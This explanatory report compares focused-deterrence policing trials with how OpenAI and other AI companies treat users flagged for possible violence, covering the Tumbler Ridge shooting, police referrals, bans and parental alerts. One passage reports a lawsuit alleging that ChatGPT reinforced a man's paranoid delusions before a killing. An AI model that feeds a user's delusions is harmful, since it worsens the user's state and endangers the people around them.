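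An evaluation of a call-in should count everyone invited, including those who stay away. People willing to attend may already be more inclined to stay out of trouble, so comparing them with people who refused could make the meeting look more effective than it was. *Opting out of Treatment* (Hamilton, Rosenfeld and Levin, 2018) examines how this self-selection affected a trial of one such meeting in St. Louis.

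#### Thames Valley

A small trial in Milton Keynes, in England's Thames Valley police area, tested a warning combined with support for people aged 11 to 25. According to the Thames Valley Violence Prevention Partnership's *Thames Valley Focused Deterrence Academic Poster* (2026), all had been suspects in a knife offense in the past year and in another knife, violent or sexual offense in the past two years. Forty-five of them were randomly assigned to the program. A police officer and a case worker met each person together, explained that further offending would have consequences, and offered a year of support. Support usually continued even if the person reoffended.

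*Crime harm*, a measure that gives serious offenses more weight, was 54% lower in the program group, according to the College of Policing's *Focussed deterrence (FD) for habitual knife carriers*. The number of violent offenses was 28% lower, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Brennan and colleagues report averages of 1.24 offenses per person in the program group and 1.73 in the comparison group. With so few people, one or two very serious crimes could change the harm figure a lot.

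The other results weren't significant, but the partnership's poster says that "collectively they show positive results". However, they come from the same few people and partly count the same offenses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The benefits were clearest among the 20 people under 18, 17 of whom engaged with the program. Most of the 25 adults never engaged, and staff couldn't contact seven of them, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the effects of warning adults.

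#### Massachusetts

Three neighboring Massachusetts cities, Cambridge, Everett and Somerville, tested a program for their most prolific offenders. Police gave each person a "social harm" score based on a shared regional database (CNA, *Site Highlight*). Uchida, Swatt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned some of the 150 highest-scoring people to be invited to meet with a detective and a social worker (*A Randomized Control Trial of a Targeted High-Risk Offender Program*). After about a year, those invited and those not invited didn't differ significantly in how soon they faced a new criminal charge in court.

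The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Individuals*, part of a database of policing studies, classifies this trial as "very rigorous" and its result as a "backfire effect", which is a stronger conclusion than Uchida and colleagues draw. A trial of 150 people could easily miss a moderate effect in either direction, so it neither establishes a backfire nor rules one out. The result is also a reason not to assume that a meeting with a detective and a social worker will help. Uchida and colleagues note that the program lacked the leverage over offenders that focused deterrence usually has. Attendance was voluntary, and people chose at the meeting whether to join.

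#### Detroit

Detroit's program seems to have had better results among people who attended call-ins than it did overall. At the call-ins, officials told them that violence was unacceptable and that the police were working to remove violent people from the community, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*. WDET's *Justice Department gives Detroit crime reduction programs ‘no effects’ ratings* reports that attendees were 29% less likely to be arrested afterwards than similar people, and 47% less likely to be arrested for violence. Yet CrimeSolutions rates the program "Ineffective", because weapons arrests and shooting victimization didn't change significantly in either age group studied.

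Perhaps the call-ins reached too few people to affect the wider figures. Attendees may also have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't see. Michigan State University improved the comparison by matching people on gang affiliation as well as on gender, race and earlier arrests, but attendance wasn't randomly assigned. Even so, a blunt threat at a compulsory meeting doesn't seem to have provoked widespread defiance.

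#### Five English cities

By far the largest of these trials is unfinished. Brennan and colleagues are evaluating programs in Coventry, Wolverhampton, Leicester, Nottingham and Manchester for people aged 14 and over who have been or may become involved in group violence. By August 2025 the trial had randomly assigned 2,976 people. The interim report of April 2026 covers how the programs worked in practice but gives no results on reoffending.

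The programs reached 1,077 people, 73% of those assigned to them, and 29% of those reached accepted support. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 20% reduction in violent offenses across everyone assigned, which would require a reduction of about 27% among the people reached (0.20 ÷ 0.73). The trial should also detect a rise in violence of similar size, which makes it the best test so far of whether such warnings backfire.

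The interim findings suggest that it is hard to deliver a warning and an offer of help equally well. Programs led by violence reduction units (local partnerships of public services) spent more time getting to know people and persuaded many more to accept support, but they delivered the warning less consistently. Police-led programs emphasized structure and compliance more. Some participants said they were interested only to get out of custody or to make the support worker leave them alone. Long court delays also made it harder to convince people that offending would have consequences.

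#### People who already had a record

Most people in these studies had been arrested before. In Stockton they averaged nine earlier arrests, and 85% of those referred for a warning in Baltimore had at least one. In the Boston study of minor offenses, avoiding prosecution helped people without a criminal record but had no clear benefit for people with one. Call-ins may do little damage because the people who attend have been officially labeled for years, whereas being flagged might be the first such label for a chatbot user with no record.

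Some trials also left out the people who most resemble the AI users who raise concern. The New York trial excluded anyone with a mental health diagnosis, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *New York State Gun Violence Reduction Project*. The Thames Valley program excluded people already in Prevent, the British program for those at risk of being drawn into terrorism. A warning designed for gang members may not have the same effect on a suicidal teenager or a man absorbed in extremist material.

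### Surveillance, selection and uneven results

Focused deterrence gives the police a reason to watch people who haven't been charged with anything new, and it can lead to arrests for things other than shootings. When Baltimore police arrested the people they had targeted, most of the recorded charges were for weapons or selling drugs. Jeff Butts of John Jay College in New York told Vital City, a policy journal, that relying on law enforcement for public safety leads toward a police state. Caterina Roman, who studied a version of the program in Washington, D.C., accepts that focused deterrence reduces violence but says it can still harm people, and she objects that researchers don't ask who bears the burden.

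Supporters reply that the alternative is often worse. Jeremy Travis, a philanthropy executive who has promoted the method, told the same journal that it saves lives, and people in violent neighborhoods have the most to gain from that. Total arrests in the Baltimore district didn't rise, which supports their case. According to the 2026 review by Braga and colleagues, residents generally viewed these programs positively in the studies that covered their opinions.

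Residents' approval and district arrest totals don't show what happens to someone who gets a warning by mistake, so neither point fully answers Roman. A visit from a detective might frighten that person's family or damage a friendship without appearing in crime data. The Center for Justice Innovation (2022), which helped run a program for people leaving prison, similarly complains that its own three evaluations relied almost entirely on arrests and crime rates. None of the three found a significant deterrent effect.

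Mistakes seem likely, given how programs select people. Some of the English sites included people who had only been suspects. In Baltimore, someone could receive a warning because a relative had been shot, though defenders can point out that this is also a way to reach a grieving brother before he retaliates. Unlike Chicago's list, which police rarely used to warn or help anyone, the Baltimore program starts from recent shootings, and staff discuss each person before approaching them. This probably reduces errors, but Kapustin and colleagues don't report how many of the people warned would never have been involved in a shooting.

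Both sides acknowledge that implementation is uneven. Boston's original program collapsed after key people changed jobs and the agencies fell out. Baltimore and Stockton each abandoned the method twice. In nearly a third of the 24 studies in the earlier review, researchers reported problems serious enough to threaten the program's quality. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021), a summary of that review, notes that programs aimed at drug markets had the most trouble.

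Supporters take this as a reason to run the programs better. Kapustin and colleagues credit Baltimore's recent success to weekly reviews, close management and steady backing from the mayor. That may be right, but this kind of explanation can become circular, because anyone can blame a failure on poor implementation after seeing the results. The English researchers don't yet know which of their programs reduced violence, but they have already published an account of how each one ran, which makes this harder.

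Researchers also know more about the threat than about the help. Zicari (2021) criticizes the field for not studying positive incentives properly. A trial could fill much of this gap by giving some people only a warning and others the same warning with an offer of support. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the help prevents crime directly, makes the warning seem fairer, or does neither.

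### What the method seems to depend on

The programs that worked, and the ones that fell apart, suggest several conditions. Researchers haven't tested most of them separately.

- A small number of people must cause much of the harm, and staff must be able to find them. The Western district had an estimated 615 to 735 members of criminal groups, about 2% of its population, and local police and outreach workers knew many of them. An AI company may have only an email address.
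- The warning has to name something specific that the person can stop doing, such as shooting at rivals.
- People must believe that consequences will follow. Weak leverage may have hurt the Massachusetts program, and slow courts made this harder in England. A company can close an account at once, but that is a minor threat to someone considering murder.
- Help must be real, quick to arrive and useful to that person. In England, people were more likely to stay involved when they got a stable routine or a realistic way to earn a legal income. Referring someone to a helpline, as some AI companies do, is a much smaller offer.
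- Someone the person trusts should deliver at least part of the message. One Baltimore man said he listened only because an older man from his neighborhood told him to hear the team out. In England, families could open the door to a support worker or keep it shut.
- The authorities have to treat people respectfully and explain why they chose them. Everyone interviewed in Baltimore distrusted the police, but many still accepted this particular approach.
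- Staff, funding and political support must last. Stockton kept its program going through the pandemic, but the number of people it reached each year fell from 513 to 225 between 2019 and 2021.

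## What AI companies do after flagging possible violence

OpenAI usually closes the account of a user who seems violent, and in a few cases it also tells the police. Since mid-2025 it has loosened its rules for reporting users, begun alerting some parents and announced ways to step in earlier. It has published very little about what flagged users do afterwards, so outsiders can't tell whether these measures calm people down or make them more dangerous. Much of the pressure on the company comes from a school shooting in western Canada.

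### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to a young woman in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers banned the account but didn't report it to the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary said that OpenAI had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that would have met its threshold for a referral. According to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, the company confirmed that the account had raised concerns about possible violence but didn't describe the conversations.

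On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a staff member at a secondary school before killing herself (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account and gave the police that one too.

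CP24 reports that police had dealt with her several times before the shooting and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act.

Other details are less certain. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account, that some wanted to alert the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral. Edelson PC is an American law firm, and its page advertises for clients. The page also suggests that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". Staff knew about worrying conversations almost eight months before the attack, but the firm's suggestion goes well beyond anything the company has confirmed.

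The family of a girl who survived with serious injuries has sued OpenAI for negligence. To win, the family would normally have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care and that breaching that duty contributed to the girl's injuries.

Edelson PC had already sued OpenAI over two earlier cases. One concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged his messages, and the firm contends that no meaningful intervention followed. The other concerns a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her and then himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions. These suits allege that OpenAI failed to step in or that its chatbot made someone worse. Neither alleges that a sanction provoked anyone, so they wouldn't support the backfire claim even if every allegation were true.

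### What the case can and can't show

The Tumbler Ridge ban failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened her second account, but describes it as a failure of the system for catching banned users who return, which implies that she used it after the ban. She evaded the ban, and OpenAI missed a chance to intervene because it didn't know that someone whose conversations had worried its reviewers was still using ChatGPT.

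The case can't show that the ban provoked the attack, because nobody knows what she would have done with her account still open. The long gap between the ban and the attack is weak evidence against a sudden angry reaction, but resentment can also build slowly. Police had also taken her into custody under a mental health law more than once. If the way officials treated her did push her towards violence, it would be very hard to isolate the effect of the chatbot ban.

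It is equally uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the killings. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent them. A report might have given officers the information they lacked and led them to look for weapons. Or they might have visited, found no grounds to act, and left, most of a year before the attack.

This account became famous because of what its owner did later. OpenAI has probably banned other people for similar conversations who never hurt anybody, and journalists have had no reason to write about them. To judge whether the reviewers made a bad decision in June 2025, one would need to see all the accounts that looked like this one at the time.

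### When to tell the police

According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that it keeps its threshold for police referrals high because referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. O'Leary also mentions users' privacy. Research on court labels gives this argument some support, though the strongest of those studies excluded people accused of violence.

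Canadian officials thought OpenAI should have worried more about reporting too few people than too many. They summoned its safety team and warned that they would regulate the company if it didn't change, Turki reports. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI hadn't alerted the police. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Edelson PC asks whether OpenAI's policies accounted for the risk of staying silent, or only for the risk of reporting too many people.

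It helps to write the trade-off down. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone if the company stays silent, and *q* the share of such attacks that a report to the police would prevent. Let *H* be the harm an attack does, and *C* the harm a report does to a person who was never going to attack. On average, a report does more good than harm when

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and that reporting a would-be attacker prevents the attack one time in five. The company should then report anyone whose chance of attacking is above roughly 0.5%. If reporting prevents the attack only one time in 50, the threshold rises to almost 5%.

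OpenAI's argument about distress concerns *C*, which should also include lost jobs and any violence that a visit provokes in someone who would otherwise have been harmless. The families and ministers are mostly talking about *H*. Neither side has said much about *q*, although it makes a tenfold difference in this example and the earlier police contacts in Tumbler Ridge put it in doubt. *q* could even be negative if a visit hurried someone into an attack they were still hesitating over.

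OpenAI's own rule instead depends on whether the risk is imminent and credible. A person with a 10% chance of attacking someone within the next year would easily pass the formula's test, but might have no plan for this week. The reviewers who saw no imminent planning in June 2025 may have been right that there was none. If so, they applied the rule correctly, but the rule was badly suited to someone who would attack months later.

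OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users. Reviewers may now refer a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioral experts help them with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still includes the word "imminent", so the company presumably now interprets the word more broadly.

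That assurance is easy to give after the event, when everybody knows which account mattered. A better test would mix the file with hundreds of others from the same months, remove the names, and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which they would report. This would also show how many harmless people get reported to the police under the looser rule, a number O'Leary doesn't give.

O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, places the work on new criteria "several months" earlier, which suggests that it began before the shooting. If the criteria were in force by then, OpenAI may also have missed a second chance to identify this account in time, by applying them to accounts it had already banned. The letter doesn't mention such a review.

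### Where the referrals lead

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026, but it published no earlier figure, so it is unclear how much its looser criteria raised the number. It also reported receiving 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of the year. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to contact police about urgent cases far more often than governments contact it.

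OpenAI stated that the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cited two news stories, with links. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, followed the links. One story was about a Florida cyberstalking case. The other was a Kyrgyz website's summary of a BBC report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and is now free, but he has to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

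If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty, and objects that investigators received only what the farmer typed, not ChatGPT's replies. That objection is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because a sentence can look different if the chatbot had just proposed a story or asked a leading question. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation for this reason.

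The case also shows that a referral can have much more serious consequences than a ban. The man lost almost two months of freedom and contact with his son before any court had convicted him, and news sites on other continents covered the story. If he turns out to be innocent, he will have suffered much the same harm as the wrongly labeled people in the court studies, and probably more.

### The other measures of 2026

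On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced several more safeguards, to start within weeks. They differ in how clearly they single a person out, which matters because people can only react to a label they know about. The table lists the new safeguards alongside the existing measures.

| Measure | Whom it affects | What the user is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks | Everyone | The topic is restricted |
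| Less practical information about weapons | Users who seem to be under 18 | The topic is restricted |
| More cautious answers | Users whose recent chats show warning signs | Possibly nothing |
| Ended chats, then a paused account | Users who seem fixated on violence | OpenAI is worried about them |
| Ban and alert to parents | Teenagers with linked accounts who broke the rules on violence | OpenAI has banned them and their parents know |
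| Report to the police | Users who seem an imminent and credible risk | Possibly nothing until officers arrive |

Constantin reports that ChatGPT limits what it says about past attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It won't reconstruct an attack or explain how the attacker got the weapons, even if the facts are elsewhere online. This will annoy some historians and journalists. But applying the same rule to everyone doesn't single out any user as a suspect, so it is unlikely to change how a borderline user sees themselves.

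Ending a chat is riskier. A man typing out revenge fantasies may cool off when the conversation stops, or he may feel rejected even by a machine. OpenAI has published no evidence either way. It hasn't defined the warning signs, and Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI says it is still working on how to recognize them reliably. Pausing an account seems better than closing it, since the user still has something to lose and the company can still reach them.

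### Telling parents

*OpenAI Will Start Notifying Parents If Their Teen Has Been Kicked Off* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would alert parents whose teenagers it bans. The alerts depend on linked accounts, so they miss families who never linked accounts and teenagers who use an account their parents don't know about. OpenAI is working on a similar alert for paused accounts.

Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI introduced this protection for its earlier alerts about teenagers in acute distress, which give parents only the information they need to keep the child safe. This sensibly protects teenagers' privacy, but a parent who hears that OpenAI banned their child over violence has to guess whether the child was writing a horror story or planning to stab a classmate.

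The distress alerts may also be unreliable. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes tests with more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but this triggered no alerts about these topics. They did not test the violence alerts, which should be easier to get right because they follow a ban that OpenAI has already decided on, while distress alerts depend on software and reviewers noticing that something is wrong.

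Adults may get something similar. In April OpenAI promised a "trusted contact" feature, which would let a user choose someone for the company to contact if the user seems to need support. This avoids much of the humiliation of an unexpected visit, because the user chose the person and agreed in advance. But someone who is isolated or planning an attack seems unlikely to sign up.

### Help for people who may hurt others

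After the shooting, O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would direct people to local support, such as a helpline, when it knows where they are. This applies to people who are in distress or trying to do something the rules forbid. The chatbot also encourages users in distress to contact a mental health professional or someone they trust.

All of this leaves the next step to the user. OpenAI employs or consults mental health experts on violence, but it describes their role as helping staff assess difficult cases. It has not described a counselor contacting a flagged user, or a service that takes over when the company closes an account.

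Help for other problems is further along than help for violence. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announced interventions that interrupt harmful behavior and point the person towards help. They resemble the warnings that Google and the search engine Ahmia show to people looking for abuse material, and there is some evidence that those warnings work. For violence, OpenAI says only that it is working with mental health and violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier.

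Anthropic also treats suicide separately from violence. It has a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but the enforcement steps it lists for people who break its rules don't include offering counseling. The enforcement policies of Google and Kimi don't include it either.

A practical reason for the difference is that a suicidal person usually has a crisis line to call, whereas a man thinking about shooting his former boss may not know of any service that would talk to him, and may fear that it would call the police. He might have more reason to trust an anonymous service, like the self-help program that Ahmia's users clicked on, but that program was for people attracted to children, and people with a grudge may respond differently.

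### How this compares with a call-in

OpenAI meets some of the conditions that call-ins seem to need, but misses others that are probably more important.

OpenAI's approach differs most from the Thames Valley trial in that it ends contact. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it decides that someone has committed an offense that merits a ban, and it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for people who use its tools to assist violence. In the trial, support usually continued even if the person reoffended. A ban makes sense for someone who wants help building a bomb, but with a borderline user it prevents the company from repeating its warning or offer of help. Users can also get around a ban, as the attacker in Tumbler Ridge did by using another account.

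OpenAI's only serious threat is to report a user to the police. Its public policies mention this, but few users read them, and they don't warn anyone personally. The threat of a police report can't deter someone who doesn't expect one.

Most people in the English trial didn't accept support even when staff offered it in person, so a line of text with a phone number would probably do worse. A parent or trusted contact who knew what to say could sometimes be the respected messenger that call-ins rely on.

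OpenAI's treatment of sanctioned users is only partly fair. The company says it will reverse a sanction if an appeal succeeds, but users have to appeal by email or through customer support, and may not know what they did wrong. This process offers them much less than a conversation with a detective and a community worker would, though it is also less frightening.

An AI company such as OpenAI can notice a change in someone's conversations within minutes and respond privately, whereas the police may not learn about that person until after a shooting. But the company is judging people by what they type, and many of them will never become violent.

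### What the companies haven't published

The main transparency pages of OpenAI and Anthropic leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge whether a sanction backfired.

| Outcome | What the companies have published | What would be more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat violations | No rates on either main transparency page | How many warned, paused and unsanctioned users broke the violence rules again, with equal monitoring |
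| Evasion | Individual cases | How many banned users came back, and how long the company took to find them |
| Appeals | Anthropic's totals for all bans; OpenAI's complaint data for the EU | Appeals and reversals for violence bans alone |
| Referrals | OpenAI's total for one quarter and two news stories | What police found, what they did, and whether the person later hurt anyone |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and granted 1,700 of them, or about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it banned almost eight times as many accounts and granted about 11% of appeals. The number of appeals for every 1,000 bans barely changed, at about 35. Anthropic could have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of people, and these totals are not enough to tell which.

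European law requires more detail. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to spreadsheets that cover complaints and sanctions in the European Union. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so the figures don't show how often it used each. That is a problem for studying backfire, because one of the main things a company would want to know is whether warnings work better than suspensions. OpenAI also counts one piece of content several times if it led to several sanctions.

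Even if OpenAI published the outcomes of its referrals to police, they would need careful interpretation. An arrest can mean that a report stopped an attack, or only that officers searched someone's home and found drugs. The best result might be that police find a distressed teenager and get them to a doctor without arresting anyone, but a company that counted arrests as successes would record that case as a failure.

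OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with another every six months. It has promised anonymized examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, ended chats or referrals by country. OpenAI will also choose the examples. It would have least reason to include users who got worse after a ban, and it might never hear about those who left for another service.
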